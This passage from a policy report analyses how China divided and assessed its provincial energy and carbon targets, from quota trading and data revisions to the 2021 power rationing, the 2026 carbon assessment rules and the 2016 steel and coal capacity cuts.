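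Not everyone thought the provinces deserved relief. According to Dialogue Earth, sources close to the planning commissions of Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi told China Energy News that their provinces had missed targets because they approved too many energy-hungry projects too quickly. Dialogue Earth also reports that one expert saw no need to change the targets just because some provinces had failed to meet them.

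### Renewable power

A limit on all energy restricts wind and solar power along with coal. Yang Fuqiang, a researcher at Peking University's Institute of Energy, told Dialogue Earth that China should encourage renewables and control fossil fuels, especially coal.

The central government had already made some allowance for this. In its plan for 2016–2020, the State Council exempted renewable energy beyond planned levels from the targets for both total energy use and energy intensity. The 2021 scheme was narrower. It exempted renewable power only from the total, and only for provinces that did unusually well against their renewable targets. Each province has a minimum share of its electricity that must come from renewables, and a higher incentive share. A province that uses 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, with a minimum share of 20% and an incentive share of 22%, can deduct nothing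 from its total if 21% of its electricity is renewable. If 23% is renewable, it can deduct everything above the minimum, which is 3 terawatt-hours.

That jump did not last long. In December 2021, China's leaders decided at their annual economic conference that new renewable energy and energy used as raw material should not count towards the limit on total consumption. One official reason was that the economy needed ample room to use energy. The NDRC and two other agencies signed the detailed notice on renewables on 15 August 2022, and the government published it on 16 November (Zheng 2022, *Clean power use gains support*). For 2021–2025, assessors would deduct all growth in a province's use of renewable electricity since 2020, whether or not the province had met its target for the renewable share.

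Renewable electricity still counts towards energy intensity, so a province that adds many aluminium smelters running on hydropower can meet its target for total energy use but miss its intensity target.

The agencies chose green certificates as proof of renewable consumption. Generators receive certificates for the renewable power they produce and can in principle sell them. A province's renewable consumption for the year is the amount covered by the certificates its users hold. So a factory on the coast could buy certificates from a distant wind farm, and its province could deduct the energy. This is much like buying quota from another province, except that the two provincial governments don't have to negotiate a deal.

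### Energy used as raw material

Chemical plants use some of their oil, gas and coal as raw materials. The NDRC announced on 1 November 2022 that this use would no longer count under energy controls, according to *Raw material consumption not included in energy controls* (Zheng, 2022). Climate Cooperation China's *NDRC and NEA* lists the products covered, including ammonia, alcohols and the olefins used to make plastics. Fuel that the plants burn for heat or power still counts.

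The exclusion for energy used as raw material goes further than the one for renewables because it applies to energy intensity as well as total consumption. It also covers a lot of energy. The consultancy arm of Mysteel, a Chinese commodity data firm, estimated that 22% of the petroleum consumed in 2020 was used as raw material. It calculated that leaving out raw material use changes the measured fall in national energy intensity over 2015–2020 by 1.6 percentage points, to 13.8%. For comparison, the target for the following five years was a fall of 13.5%.

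The NDRC denied that it was encouraging chemical projects, and it kept counting energy used as raw material in the energy-saving reviews that new plants must pass. But under Shanxi's rules of January 2023, officials subtract raw material from energy consumption in both the base year and the target year and leave GDP unchanged. A new chemical plant therefore adds its full value to GDP but only part of its energy to consumption, so a province can lower its measured energy intensity by making more chemicals. When Shanxi's officials review a project, they include raw material when judging whether its efficiency is acceptable, but exclude it when estimating the project's effect on local targets.

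### How a province passes above its ceiling

A hypothetical province used 200 Mtce in 2020, and its ceiling for 2025 is 225 Mtce. It actually uses 245, which is 9% too much. It has built wind farms and expanded its chemical industry, and it is host to one centrally approved project. Its account for 2025 could look like this, if officials also take the raw material used in 2020 out of the ceiling:

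| Item | Mtce |
|---|---|
| Energy used in 2025 | 245 |
| Raw material | −15 |
| Growth in renewable electricity since 2020 | −14 |
| Centrally approved project | −4 |
| **Consumption that counts** | **212** |
| Original ceiling | 225 |
| Raw material used in 2020 | −10 |
| **Ceiling that applies** | **215** |

The province passes with 3 Mtce to spare. Suppose it must also cut energy intensity by 13%, and its GDP has grown by 40%. If all its energy use counted, the cut would be only 12.5% and it would fail. With energy used as raw material excluded, its consumption rose from 190 to 230 Mtce, so the cut is 13.5% and it passes this test too.

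None of this involves false reporting, and each deduction has a sensible reason. The province has still used 20 Mtce more than the State Council's limit was supposed to allow. If the limit is meant to reduce carbon emissions, the 14 Mtce of renewable power does little harm. The other deductions are harder to defend on that basis, particularly the one for the project, since it depends on who approved the plant rather than what the plant burns.

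### Energy budgets and who comes first

A province also has to decide who may use the energy it is allowed. The State Council's 2016 plan called for gradually phasing in energy budgets at provincial, city and county level. In the 2021 scheme, the NDRC told every province to draw up a budget and give priority to households, modern services, high-technology industries and advanced manufacturing, without ranking the four. Heavy industry is not on the list, which implies that it gets what is left.

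Putting households first makes sense after what happened in Zhejiang, but that priority can be abused, and the NDRC forbade anyone to run energy-intensive plants under the pretext of household supply. Provinces could also rate industries and firms by how much they produce per unit of energy and steer energy towards the highest-rated. This is a reasonable way to get more GDP from a fixed quantity of energy, but it disadvantages makers of steel, cement and fertiliser, whose products everyone depends on, including the favoured industries.

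Shaanxi province's budget rules put numbers on such priorities. A project in an energy-intensive, high-emission industry that would use at least 50,000 tce a year must generally work with its city and county to find 40% of that energy. Other projects must find 20% if they would use at least 100,000 tce. A project that uses no more than 0.45 tce per 10,000 yuan of industrial value added is exempt. A chemical works designed to use 200,000 tce a year would thus have to find 80,000 with its city and county, while an electronics factory that uses as much energy might get its whole quota from the government.

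The replacement energy can come from closing old plants, upgrading equipment, using renewable power or buying quota. Renewable power can therefore help a project pass its review and then be excluded from the province's total.

### Trade between firms

Zhang Shuwei, who directs the Draworld Environmental Research Centre, doubted that officials could know enough to divide energy well. Zhang told Dialogue Earth that provinces differ widely in how easily they can adjust their consumption, and that top-down caps distort prices. One remedy is to let users trade their quotas. A firm that can save energy cheaply sells its spare quota to one that can't, and the total quota stays the same.

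The NDRC chose Zhejiang, Fujian, Henan and Sichuan to try this out. Its plan of 2016 scheduled the first trading for 2017 and an evaluation for 2020. The pilot provinces could set firms' quotas in three ways:

- In energy-intensive industries and those with severe overcapacity, officials could use a benchmark, which combined the firm's recent output with the energy use of the best performers in its industry and any capacity it had to cut.
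- Other firms could get the average of what they had used in recent years. This is grandfathering.
- For new capacity, officials set the quota strictly, through the energy-saving review.

Firms received most of their quota free and paid only for what they used beyond it. They reported their own consumption, third parties audited the reports, and the government checked a sample. Zhejiang limited its market to new demand, so a new user had to buy quota if its consumption exceeded the energy standard.

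Quota was valid only for the year, so firms could not hoard a surplus. This limit also made the market less useful, because a company planning a factory needed energy for decades but could buy quota for only one year at a time.

By the end of 2020, nearly 1,000 firms had taken part and traded about 5 Mtce for a little over 110 million yuan, according to *A market instrument to achieve carbon neutrality* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). That is about 22 yuan per tonne, a small fraction of what the energy itself cost. The volume was less than 1% of what the four provinces consumed in 2015 alone. The low price and volume suggest that few firms were short of quota, though the price is weaker evidence because the pilot governments set the initial prices.

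### Did the pilots save energy?

Zhang and colleagues compared the four pilot provinces with 26 others from 2006 to 2019. They used a difference-in-differences design to test whether energy use changed more in the pilot provinces than elsewhere after the policy began, and gave more weight to provinces with similar characteristics. They estimated an average saving of 43 Mtce over 2016–2019.

Even if that figure covers all four provinces together, it is more than eight times the total that firms traded. A quota can save energy without any trade if firms cut back to stay within it. But the study counts 2016 as a treatment year, although the pilots were still being designed then. The NDRC also chose provinces that had done some groundwork and were keen to take part, and these provinces might have saved more energy even without the pilots.

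*用能权交易制度与城市能源消费* (Zhang Hengshuo, Li and Yan, 2024), a later study with a better design, compared 55 cities in the pilot provinces with 223 others from 2006 to 2020, taking 2017 as the start of the pilots. The two groups had followed similar trends before then. Afterwards, electricity use per unit of GDP fell in the pilot cities relative to the others, even after the study accounted for several other energy policies. In 500 tests that each treated 55 randomly chosen cities as the pilots, the study mostly found no effect.

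The researchers report a 2.5% fall in intensity, but their estimate is a fall of 0.025 in a ratio that averages 0.091 across the sample. That is about 27%, which is hard to believe of a market this small. The statistics also treat the 55 cities as separate cases, although the government chose four whole provinces. Anything else that happened in those provinces after 2017 could produce the same pattern. The random draws do not rule this out, because they scatter the imaginary pilots over the whole country. Intensity probably did fall faster in the pilot cities, but how much of that the trading caused is unknown.

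### Selling the growth, and selling to other provinces

Shaanxi was not one of the four pilots but later set up its own market. Under its trading rules, industrial firms that use at least 5,000 tce a year can buy quota from one another or from the government. Under the detailed procedure, the government's surplus comes from energy that closed or downsized plants no longer use and from quota created by the year's GDP growth. If GDP grows by 6% and energy intensity has to fall by 3%, energy use may rise by about 2.8%, and the province can sell part of that increase as quota. Because the limit is a ratio of energy use to GDP, faster growth creates more quota for sale, whereas under a fixed total it would raise the price.

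Trade between provinces could have moved much larger amounts of quota. The 2021 scheme provided for it, but no completed purchase seems to have been reported. Provincial leaders had little reason to sell, since unused quota left room for economic growth, which counted in their own assessments. After November 2022 they also had less reason to buy, because they could deduct new renewable power and energy used as raw material from their counted consumption without paying another province.

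The scheme also left a loophole for sellers. A province that reached its incentive target for energy intensity would not be tested on its total energy use. A province that expected to reach that target could therefore have sold its spare quota, raising the buyer's ceiling, and then exceeded its own lowered ceiling without penalty.

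## How provinces were assessed, and why energy targets gave way to carbon targets

The waivers and deductions mattered because the central government judged every province once a year. The procedure changed little until carbon targets replaced energy targets. Each province reported on itself, the NDRC and other ministries checked and graded the report, and the State Council approved the grade. The result then went to the officials who decide on promotions.

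### The hundred-point score

The NDRC spelled out the steps most fully in its rules for carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP) in 2011–2015, which it wrote to carry out a State Council plan:

1. By the end of July, the province scored its own previous year and filled in a data sheet covering 22 fuels and the electricity it bought from or sold to other provinces.
2. The NDRC, MIIT, the statistics bureau and the energy and forestry agencies checked the papers.
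3. The same group made central and spot checks and proposed a grade.
4. By the end of October, the NDRC sent the grades to the State Council, which approved and published them.

Half of the 100 points depended on the target itself, with 25 for the year's cut and 25 for progress since the start of the plan. A province that fell short got points in proportion to how much of the target it had met. Provinces could earn the other 50 points for effort, for example by moving towards services, planting forests, passing targets down to their cities or setting money aside. Publicity events such as National Low-Carbon Day were worth one point.

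A province needed 60 points to pass, but it failed regardless of its score if it missed either half of the target. A province that achieved 98% of each cut and did everything else perfectly would score 99 and still fail. A province that failed had a month to send the State Council a written plan for correcting the problem. Hiding or inventing figures brought public criticism, a milder penalty than leaders might face for honestly reporting a missed target.

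Cities assessed their large energy users in a similar way. For 2020, Shanghai's economic commission scored each big industrial and telecoms firm on its energy targets and had two outside bodies visit at least 10% of the firms, as it reported in *上海市经济信息化委关于印发2020年度…考核结果的通知* (2021).

### The finish of 2010

In the second half of 2010, with the first five-year targets about to fall due, local governments in Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Hebei and elsewhere cut electricity to factories, and in a few places to homes. They were trying to bring energy use down before the year ended. All 30 provinces with a target met it, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, and most of them only just did:

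| Cut in energy intensity, compared with the target | Provinces |
|---|---|
| Below the target | 0 |
| Above it by up to 0.1 percentage points | 10 |
| By more than 0.1 and up to 0.5 points | 13 |
| By more than 0.5 and less than 1 point | 4 |
| By 1 point or more | 3 |

Of the 19 provinces with a 20% target, 14 finished between 20.00% and 20.45%. Zhejiang and Liaoning both finished at 20.01%. A margin of 0.01 percentage points equals about an hour of any province's annual energy use.

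If the provinces had simply done their best, some would have fallen just short of 20%. The cluster of results slightly above 20% is therefore good evidence that officials deliberately aimed for that figure, but poor evidence of how they reached it. They could have followed the monthly figures and cut power until they had done enough, or they could have adjusted the statistics, and either would produce the same cluster.

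In some provinces the line moved as well. Jilin finished at 22.04%, just above its lowered target of 22%.

Power cuts alone can hardly explain the results closest to target, though one or two of them could be luck. Officials would have needed to know both the year's energy use and its GDP to about one part in 8,000 to come within 0.01 points on purpose, and their figures weren't that accurate.

### Changing the starting point

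A province can improve its result by raising the figure for its base year. Suppose its energy intensity fell from 1.00 to 0.82, a cut of 18%. If its statisticians revise the first figure to 1.025, the cut becomes 20% without any change to the current year's data, which inspectors are most likely to check.

Ma and Zheng (2018), in *Biased data revisions*, compared how statistical offices in a treatment group and a control group of provinces revised figures for earlier years after China's 2008 economic census. They found that some provinces in the treatment group had raised their base-year energy consumption figures to reach the 2010 target on paper. They attribute this to the veto, together with a system in which provinces supplied their own statistics and hardly anyone checked revisions to old data.

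The comparison with a control group matters because honest revisions to energy and GDP data are common. At a Carnegie Endowment discussion in December 2010, *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China*, Wang Yanjia of Tsinghua University and Howard Gruenspecht of the US Energy Information Administration described how GDP revisions had changed estimates of China's energy efficiency. A better count of small service businesses raises GDP and lowers energy intensity without anyone saving energy. Revisions can also make targets harder to meet. In *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, Zheng, Shan and colleagues calculated that changes to the energy data had made China's mitigation challenge 5% greater, though this figure is not an estimate of fraud.

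Firms also had reasons to distort their figures. *Herding Cats*, a study of non-compliance in the energy-saving programmes for the largest industrial users, lists collusion with regulators and data manipulation among the risks of such schemes and finds that the conditions for both exist in China.

Ma and Zheng's result makes it likely that part of the crowding at 20% was statistical. The size of that part is unknown, but even a revision of 2% or 3% would have been enough to bring a province that was just short of 20% up to it.

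### A plan that nearly everyone passed and a plan that the country failed

For 2011–2015 the State Council rated ten provinces as having exceeded their energy targets, twenty as having met them, and Xinjiang as having "basically" met its target. Because no province failed, the ratings gave leaders little information, although the threat of failing may have motivated provinces.

China did worse under the next plan, cutting its energy intensity by 13.2% between 2015 and 2020 against a goal of 15%, though it kept total energy consumption within the limit of 5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent (S&P Global, 2021). Yet Li and colleagues estimate that 22 of 30 provinces met their own intensity targets.

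Both results can be true, because a large province that burns a lot of coal affects the national figure far more than Hainan does, and the provinces that failed were mostly northern ones with heavy industry. But the data are probably inconsistent as well. Li and colleagues used an independent set of emission and energy accounts and found cuts of about 33% in Shanghai, Guizhou and Sichuan, which for Sichuan is twice the official target. They caution that their results may differ from the official assessment, so the count of 22 is best treated as rough.

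The pandemic made the last year, 2020, especially bad. National energy intensity fell by only 0.1%, and it rose in seven provinces, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Bulletin on Energy Consumption Reduction Rate of Per 10,000 yuan GDP* (2021). It rose most in Inner Mongolia (6.89%), followed by Zhejiang (6.34%).

Zhejiang's total energy use grew by 10.1% in 2020, but its electricity use per unit of GDP fell slightly, which means that electricity use grew by only about 2.6%. Most of the extra energy must have been fuel used directly rather than converted to grid electricity. Officials still restricted electricity that winter, probably because it is the only form of energy they can switch off.

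### Inner Mongolia

Inner Mongolia missed its targets by more than almost any other province. Its government reported in its energy-saving plan for 2021–2025 (*内蒙古自治区“十四五”节能规划*, 2022) that none of the region's 12 prefectures had met its energy intensity target for 2016–2020. Intensity rose in six of them, and eight increased their energy use by more than the region had allowed.

Six energy-intensive industries added 75 Mtce to the region's yearly energy consumption, which was 92.6% of the total increase. The total increase was therefore about 81 Mtce, compared with the 35.7 Mtce Beijing had allowed.

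The region had approved too many new plants, and they all began production within a few years. Its equipment had not become less efficient. Its thermal power stations used 298 grams of coal equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2020, down from 314.5 in 2015, and its share of electricity from renewables exceeded its higher, "incentive" target. The region said that the officials who ran energy-saving reviews had not connected them with the energy targets, and that those who were supposed to slow approvals had not done so.

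On 9 March 2021 three Inner Mongolian agencies issued emergency measures, which SMM published in English as *Notice of Inner Mongolia Autonomous Region on Several Safeguard Measures* (2021). The measures required a 3% cut in energy intensity for the year and limited growth in energy use to about 5 Mtce, or 1.9%, compared with an average of about 16 Mtce a year under the previous plan. The two targets are consistent with GDP growth of 5%.

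To get there, the agencies went after particular industries:

- From 2021 they would approve no new capacity in a long list of products, including coke, methanol, PVC, cement, ferroalloys and aluminium. A project that was really necessary had to replace a larger amount of capacity and energy use within the region.
- Small furnaces and coke ovens had to close by the end of 2022 or 2023.
- All cryptocurrency mines had to leave by the end of April 2021.
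- Counties, prefectures and the region would each draw up an energy budget, with monthly monitoring and quarterly warnings.

The agencies also considered an exception for plants that had started up without permission. Their consultation draft would have let such a plant restart without finding new quota if the region's 2020 consumption already included its energy use. The plant would only have had to accept a penalty and complete its paperwork. The final version dropped the exception, so past consumption did not give an illegal plant a right to use energy.

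Cryptocurrency mines were the easiest target, since they used a lot of power and employed few people. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia to shut down cryptocurrency mining projects in April* (2021) reported the planned closures. Inner Mongolia later asked the public to report illegal mines, according to Frank Tang's *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown sees Inner Mongolia call on public*.

By the middle of 2021 Inner Mongolia had the largest cut in energy intensity of any province, partly because the comparison was with a very bad year. In its plan of February 2022 the regional government relaxed its control of total energy consumption and kept only the intensity target binding. Prefectures would calculate their own limits on total consumption from their intensity targets and expected growth, and could raise those limits if their economies grew faster than expected.

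### The warning list

The yearly grade comes too late to affect a province's performance in the year it covers, so in 2021 the NDRC began publishing quarterly assessments of each province's progress. Dong and Feng (2021), in *China's "dual-control" implementation*, report that this was the first time it had done so under dual control.

Caixin's *NDRC Pushes Provinces to Boost Energy Efficiency* (2021) reports that the NDRC pressed seven provinces that spring over missed first-quarter targets. On 24 May, the NDRC sent every provincial government its *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021), which gave each province one colour for energy intensity and another for total consumption. Only 10 of 30 provinces were on course to meet both targets. Reuters' *China warns two thirds of regions for missing energy targets* (2021) reports that Zhejiang, Guangdong,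 Guangxi and Yunnan were red for both.

The August edition of the table, *2021年上半年各地区能耗双控目标完成情况晴雨表*, covered the first half of 2021. Red means a very severe situation, orange a fairly severe one and green generally smooth progress.

| Warning | Provinces, for energy intensity | Provinces, for total consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 8 |
| Orange | 10 | 5 |
| Green | 11 | 17 |

The nine provinces with a red warning for energy intensity, where intensity had risen, faced an immediate penalty. The NDRC told them to stop energy-saving reviews of energy-intensive, high-emission projects for the rest of 2021 in every prefecture where intensity had risen, and to submit a list of those prefectures within 20 working days. This froze new heavy industry in those prefectures, except for major projects in national plans.

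Seven of the nine provinces rated red for intensity were also red for total consumption. Only Hubei was green for intensity but red for the total. Its energy use had fallen by 6.1% in 2020, the year the pandemic began there, and its recovery counted toward the limit on growth like any other increase.

The recovery also explains many of the other red warnings. Foreign demand for Chinese goods was booming while services were still weak, so the economy shifted towards manufacturing. According to Argus' *China issues new warnings over provincial energy use*, electricity use in Shaanxi and Qinghai was growing more than 1.9 times as fast as GDP, compared with 1.28 times nationally. Provincial leaders could do little about that within a few months except make factories use less electricity.

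### Rationing in 2021

The NDRC announced its scheme for improving dual control on 16 September, and within days some of the provinces that had received warnings began to ration power and restrict production. Altogether, the power cuts reached about two-thirds of the country.

Many people blamed the energy targets. Dong and Feng thought a coal shortage was the main cause and the targets contributed. S&P Global likewise said the targets had set off a crisis that had been building for months.

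Coal was scarce because demand had jumped. According to Dong and Feng, electricity consumption in the first half of 2021 was 17% higher than a year earlier. Energy Foundation China's *Coal Information Updates Issue 2* (2022) reports that the national coal association called supply "generally stable" in that period. That supply did not meet the higher demand. S&P Global cites an estimate by the investment bank CICC that power stations near the coast had about ten days of coal by late September.

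Electricity prices made the shortage worse. The government regulated what coal-fired power stations could charge, and where the benchmark price rose in 2021, it rose by only 10%. If coal makes up 60% of a power station's costs and doubles in price, total costs rise by 60%, and the station loses money on every unit it sells. Its owner then has a reason to buy less coal and to shut the station down, citing repairs.

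Comparing the places that lost power with the warning list helps separate the causes of the cuts. Ten provinces had a red warning for at least one target, and they mainly cut supplies to energy-intensive industry, as officials trying to meet a target would. But the power cuts affected about twice as many provinces. Homes lost power in the north-east, including in Jilin, which had green warnings for both targets. Officials there didn't need to cut power to homes to satisfy the NDRC, so those cuts must have come from a shortage of electricity.

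Guangdong and Jiangsu, which together had more than 20% of the country's industrial capacity, were rated red on both targets. Factories there stopped because of both the targets and the power shortage, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. The targets probably determined which factories stopped and how early, but China would have been short of power even without them.

The NDRC had designed the limits to guide investment over five years. But governors who got a red warning in August had only until December to respond, which was too little time to rebuild an aluminium industry. The flexibility in the September scheme and the later decision to judge intensity only at the end of the five years removed much of that pressure.

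### Why count carbon

Relaxing the targets did not deal with the more basic objection that they treated wind power like coal. The relation between energy intensity and carbon intensity is simple:

carbon emissions / GDP = (energy / GDP) × (carbon emissions / energy)

An energy-intensity target rewards a province only for using less energy per unit of GDP. A province can meet a carbon-intensity target that way or by emitting less carbon per unit of energy. Between 2015 and 2020, China's energy intensity fell by 13.2% and its carbon intensity by 18.8%, so carbon per unit of energy must have fallen by about 6.5%, a reduction for which provinces got little credit in the energy assessment.

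Assessing provinces on energy intensity could punish one that was doing well on climate. Li and colleagues found that Guangxi missed its energy-intensity target for 2016–2020, although it got 26% of its energy from non-fossil sources, against a national goal of about 15%, and its carbon emissions from energy fell by 2%. Liaoning, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Hebei met their energy targets but missed their carbon targets.

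The difference between saving energy and cutting emissions mattered less under the 2006–2010 plan, because nearly all of China's energy came from fossil fuels. Energy was also far easier to measure than emissions. In 2021, Dong and Feng still thought that saving energy was the more effective tool, because China had better systems for measuring and checking energy than carbon.

Energy targets gave way to carbon targets in stages. After the deductions for renewable power and raw material, statisticians also removed non-fossil energy and raw material from the national energy-intensity figure. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, dates this to 2024. The figure then covered only the fossil fuel that China burned per unit of GDP, which is close to a measure of carbon.

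The plan for 2026–2030 dropped the binding target for energy intensity. It sets binding targets to cut carbon intensity by 17% and to get 25% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Q&A*). It does not cap total emissions.

### The carbon assessment of 2026

The Party leadership and the State Council published the new assessment rules in April 2026. They apply to provincial performance from that year, and the first yearly assessment takes place in 2027. Provincial Party committees now share responsibility for the results with provincial governments, and the Party's Organisation Department, which manages senior appointments, oversees the work.

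Each province drafts its own plan for reaching peak emissions, with five-year and yearly targets. The NDRC reviews the draft, and the central leadership approves it. The province must then carry out the plan.

Assessors look at five control indicators: total carbon emissions, the cut in carbon intensity, coal consumption, oil consumption and the non-fossil share of energy. Supporting indicators cover fields such as energy saving, industry, construction, transport and carbon trading. The ministry responsible for an indicator rates every province as having met it or not. The NDRC makes spot checks and can hire outside verifiers.

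| | Carbon-intensity rules, 2011–2015 | Carbon rules from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 100 points, with partial credit | Pass or fail on each indicator |
| What fails a province | Missing the yearly or cumulative target, or scoring under 60 | Missing one control indicator or three supporting ones |
| Top grade | 90 points | Every indicator met |
| Time to submit a plan for correction | One month | 30 working days |
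| False reporting | Public criticism | Automatic "unqualified" if it seriously distorts the result, and punishment of those responsible |

The clearest improvement is the treatment of falsification. A leader who was going to miss a target used to have little to lose by inventing figures. Invented figures now bring the same grade as a missed target, plus disciplinary action, but only if someone discovers them. Assessors are to rely mainly on national statistics, and may use data from the carbon market and other ministries where those statistics are missing or late.

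A province that narrowly misses one of the five control indicators is rated "unqualified", just like one that misses all five. If a province had a 90% chance of meeting each indicator, and the chances were independent, it would meet all five only 59% of the time. Burning less coal helps with nearly all of them, so its odds would be better than that, but it would still want to aim beyond each target to leave a margin.

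Each province drafts its own plan, which gives it an obvious place to open with a low offer. It has at least as much reason to do so now as it had under the energy targets. The NDRC can also make allowances when a natural disaster or another event beyond anyone's control affects a result.

Total emissions are a control indicator for every province, but the national plan gives no total for the provinces' figures to add up to. Patel quotes Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, who expects that a national cap may still appear later in the five-year period.

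All 31 provincial plans for 2026–2030 were out by June 2026. A review of them, *Q&A* (Liu 2026), found that every province had promised to reach peak emissions before 2030, and almost all had promised to reach a peak in their coal and oil use. None proposed a cap on gas, and 17 also planned to produce more fossil fuel. These aims can be compatible, because a province can mine coal for others to burn and the assessment counts what it consumes. There still seems to be no public table of provincial carbon targets like the one the State Council published for energy in 2016.

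### The changed definition of carbon intensity

China officially reported a 17.7% cut in carbon intensity for 2021–2025, just short of its 18% target. The yearly figures published before that had pointed to a clear failure, adding up to a cut of 12.4% on the old basis, according to Myllyvirta.

The old measure covered carbon dioxide from all fossil fuel, including fuel that chemical plants use as raw material. It left out emissions from industrial processes, such as the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off when heated to make cement. The new measure appears to include these process emissions and exclude fuel used as raw material. The government has not published the full definition, and a footnote in the statistics bureau's yearly report refers only to "energy activities and industrial production".

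Including cement helps because it adds a shrinking source. Cement output fell by 30% in the five years as construction slumped. Leaving out fossil fuel used as raw material also helps because it removes a fast-growing source, which rose from 7% to 13% of all fossil fuel consumption over the same period.

Myllyvirta tested whether these changes were enough to explain the new figure. He calculated total emissions from carbon intensity and GDP (11.2 billion tonnes in 2020), then added up the effects he could identify.

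| Change in yearly emissions, 2020–2025 | Million tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Rise from all fossil fuel use | +1,430 |
| Less cement production | −300 |
| More carbon locked into plastics and other products | −100 |
| More waste incineration and metal production | +60 |
| Rise that the new scope should give, after rounding | about 1,070 |
| Rise that the official 17.7% implies | 690 |
| **Unexplained** | **about 380** |

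The missing 380 million tonnes most likely come from the chemical industry. When a plant makes plastic from coal, only about 30% of the coal's carbon ends up in the plastic, and the plant releases the rest. If statisticians treat all of that coal as raw material and don't count the carbon released, the figures omit those emissions. Official inventories also suggest this explanation, since reported emissions from chemical processes rose by 13% from 2018 to 2021, while the use of fossil fuel as raw material rose by 29%.

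This is one analyst's reconstruction, and it rests partly on estimates, such as how much plastic China burns. Ryna Cui of the University of Maryland, one of Li's co-authors, told Myllyvirta's publisher, Carbon Brief, that limited data made the size of the change hard to verify. She also warned that using inconsistent definitions to set and track a target leaves "room for manipulation". These uncertainties don't affect the broad finding that the government judged a target it set in 2021 by a measure it adopted in 2026, and that the new measure turned a large miss into a small one.

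The change also makes the next target easier to meet. If GDP grows by 4.5% to 5% a year, a 17% cut in carbon intensity would let emissions rise by 3% to 6% by 2030. China has promised internationally to cut carbon intensity to more than 65% below its 2005 level by that year. Patel reports that, on the old measure, meeting that pledge would have required a further 23% cut in carbon intensity and a fall of about 2% in total emissions.

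The new scope makes cement less attractive to provinces and chemicals more attractive. Leaving raw material out of the energy targets had already favoured chemicals. China's next transparency report to the United Nations, due by the end of 2026, should explain how the government calculates the figure.

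## How the steel and coal closures were shared out from 2016

The energy targets mostly limited growth and left existing plants running, but in February 2016 the State Council turned to closing plants. In document No. 6, it ordered a cut of 100 to 150 million tonnes (Mt) in crude steel capacity over five years. In document No. 7 (State Council, 2016), it told the coal industry to close about 500 Mt of capacity within three to five years, and to shrink another 500 Mt and merge it into fewer, larger companies.

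The coal figure soon became 800 Mt. Lian Weiliang, a deputy head of the NDRC, explained at a State Council briefing in August 2016 that about 300 Mt of the capacity due for merging would close. The State Council also halted approvals of new steel capacity and, for three years, of new coal mines, except those that replaced a larger amount of old capacity.

In the coal document, the State Council made firms mainly responsible for closing capacity. Local governments had to write and carry out the plans, and the central government would provide money.

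### The surplus in 2015

China's steelmakers could produce 1,127 Mt of crude steel in 2015 but made only 804 Mt, leaving 323 Mt, or 29% of capacity, idle, according to Kawabata and Yin's *Policies to Reduce Excess Capacity in the Chinese Iron and Steel Industry* (2020), which draws on official statistics and interviews with firms and industry bodies. Output had fallen for the first time since 1981, and steel prices had dropped to their lowest in decades. State-owned steelmakers lost 4.9 yuan on every 100 yuan of sales, while private ones earned 4.0 yuan. Mills exported 112 Mt of steel, almost a quarter of world trade. These exports, many of them cheap bars and semi-finished products, caused trade disputes.

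The surplus in coal was larger still. Xinhua's *China stops approving new coal mines* (2016) reported that the country had about 11,000 mines with a total capacity of 5.7 billion tonnes at the end of 2015. They produced only 3.75 billion tonnes that year. The government had already closed 7,250 mines in the previous five years, but their average capacity was only about 77,000 tonnes a year, compared with over 500,000 for the mines that remained.

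Steel had also been through earlier rounds of closures. Officials retired 95 Mt of steelmaking capacity between 2011 and 2015, but total capacity still grew because nothing effectively stopped firms from building more. Kawabata and Yin find surplus capacity both at large state-owned firms, which lost money but stayed open on subsidies, and at small private mills, which kept their costs down by neglecting pollution control.

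Lian gave a practical reason not to leave the problem to the market. A firm that closes a plant has to deal with its workers and debts, so it may prefer to keep the plant and wait for others to close theirs. If they do, prices recover and the firm that waited gains most.

### From a national total to named furnaces

The ministries spent most of the first half of 2016 dividing the steel target. Zhou Changyi, who headed MIIT's raw materials department, told the August briefing that proposals had gone up and down between Beijing and the provinces several times. The process went roughly like this:

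1. Each province listed the firms and equipment it proposed to close and added up their capacity. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees firms owned by the central government, handled those firms separately.
2. The ministries reviewed the proposals and negotiated changes.
3. The provinces and SASAC filed their plans with the State Council, along with a register of their steel furnaces. This register is the filed equipment list, which later determined what capacity a firm could use in a swap.
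4. In June the ministries signed responsibility agreements with the provinces. The agreements for steel named the firms and the equipment that would close.
5. Provinces made agreements of their own with cities and firms.

Provinces did not always sign with Beijing first. Hebei, the largest steel province, signed agreements with its cities and steelmakers on 26 May, before the agreements with Beijing, according to Kallanish's *Hebei forces steelmakers to cut capacity* (2016).

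Zhou said the ministries insisted on named equipment because they wanted a net reduction. A province that promises only a tonnage can argue afterwards about which plants it meant.

The central government also had to decide what counted as capacity on these lists. Liaoning's list for 2016 included induction furnaces at 16 firms, which melted scrap into low-grade steel, mostly outside the official statistics. The central government refused to count them towards the target because closing them would not reduce the recorded total.

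Closures started slowly. By the end of July, firms had removed 21 Mt of steel capacity, 47% of the year's 45 Mt target, and about 95 Mt of coal capacity, 38% of the 250 Mt target. Fortune (2016) reported that some local officials were worried about economic growth. Lian also complained that many firms had scheduled their closures for the last quarter, or even December. Hebei planned to leave about 6 of its 14 Mt until December.

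Steel and coal prices were already rising by then. The closures are unlikely to be the main reason, although Lian gave them most of the credit, because firms had removed less than 2% of capacity in either industry and far more than that had been standing idle. A limit on the number of days that mines could work better explains the rise in coal prices. Rising prices made the remaining closures harder in one respect, because a mill that could make money again had less reason to close.

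The year still ended well ahead of target. The government reported cuts of 65 Mt in steel and 290 Mt in coal.

### What decided the shares

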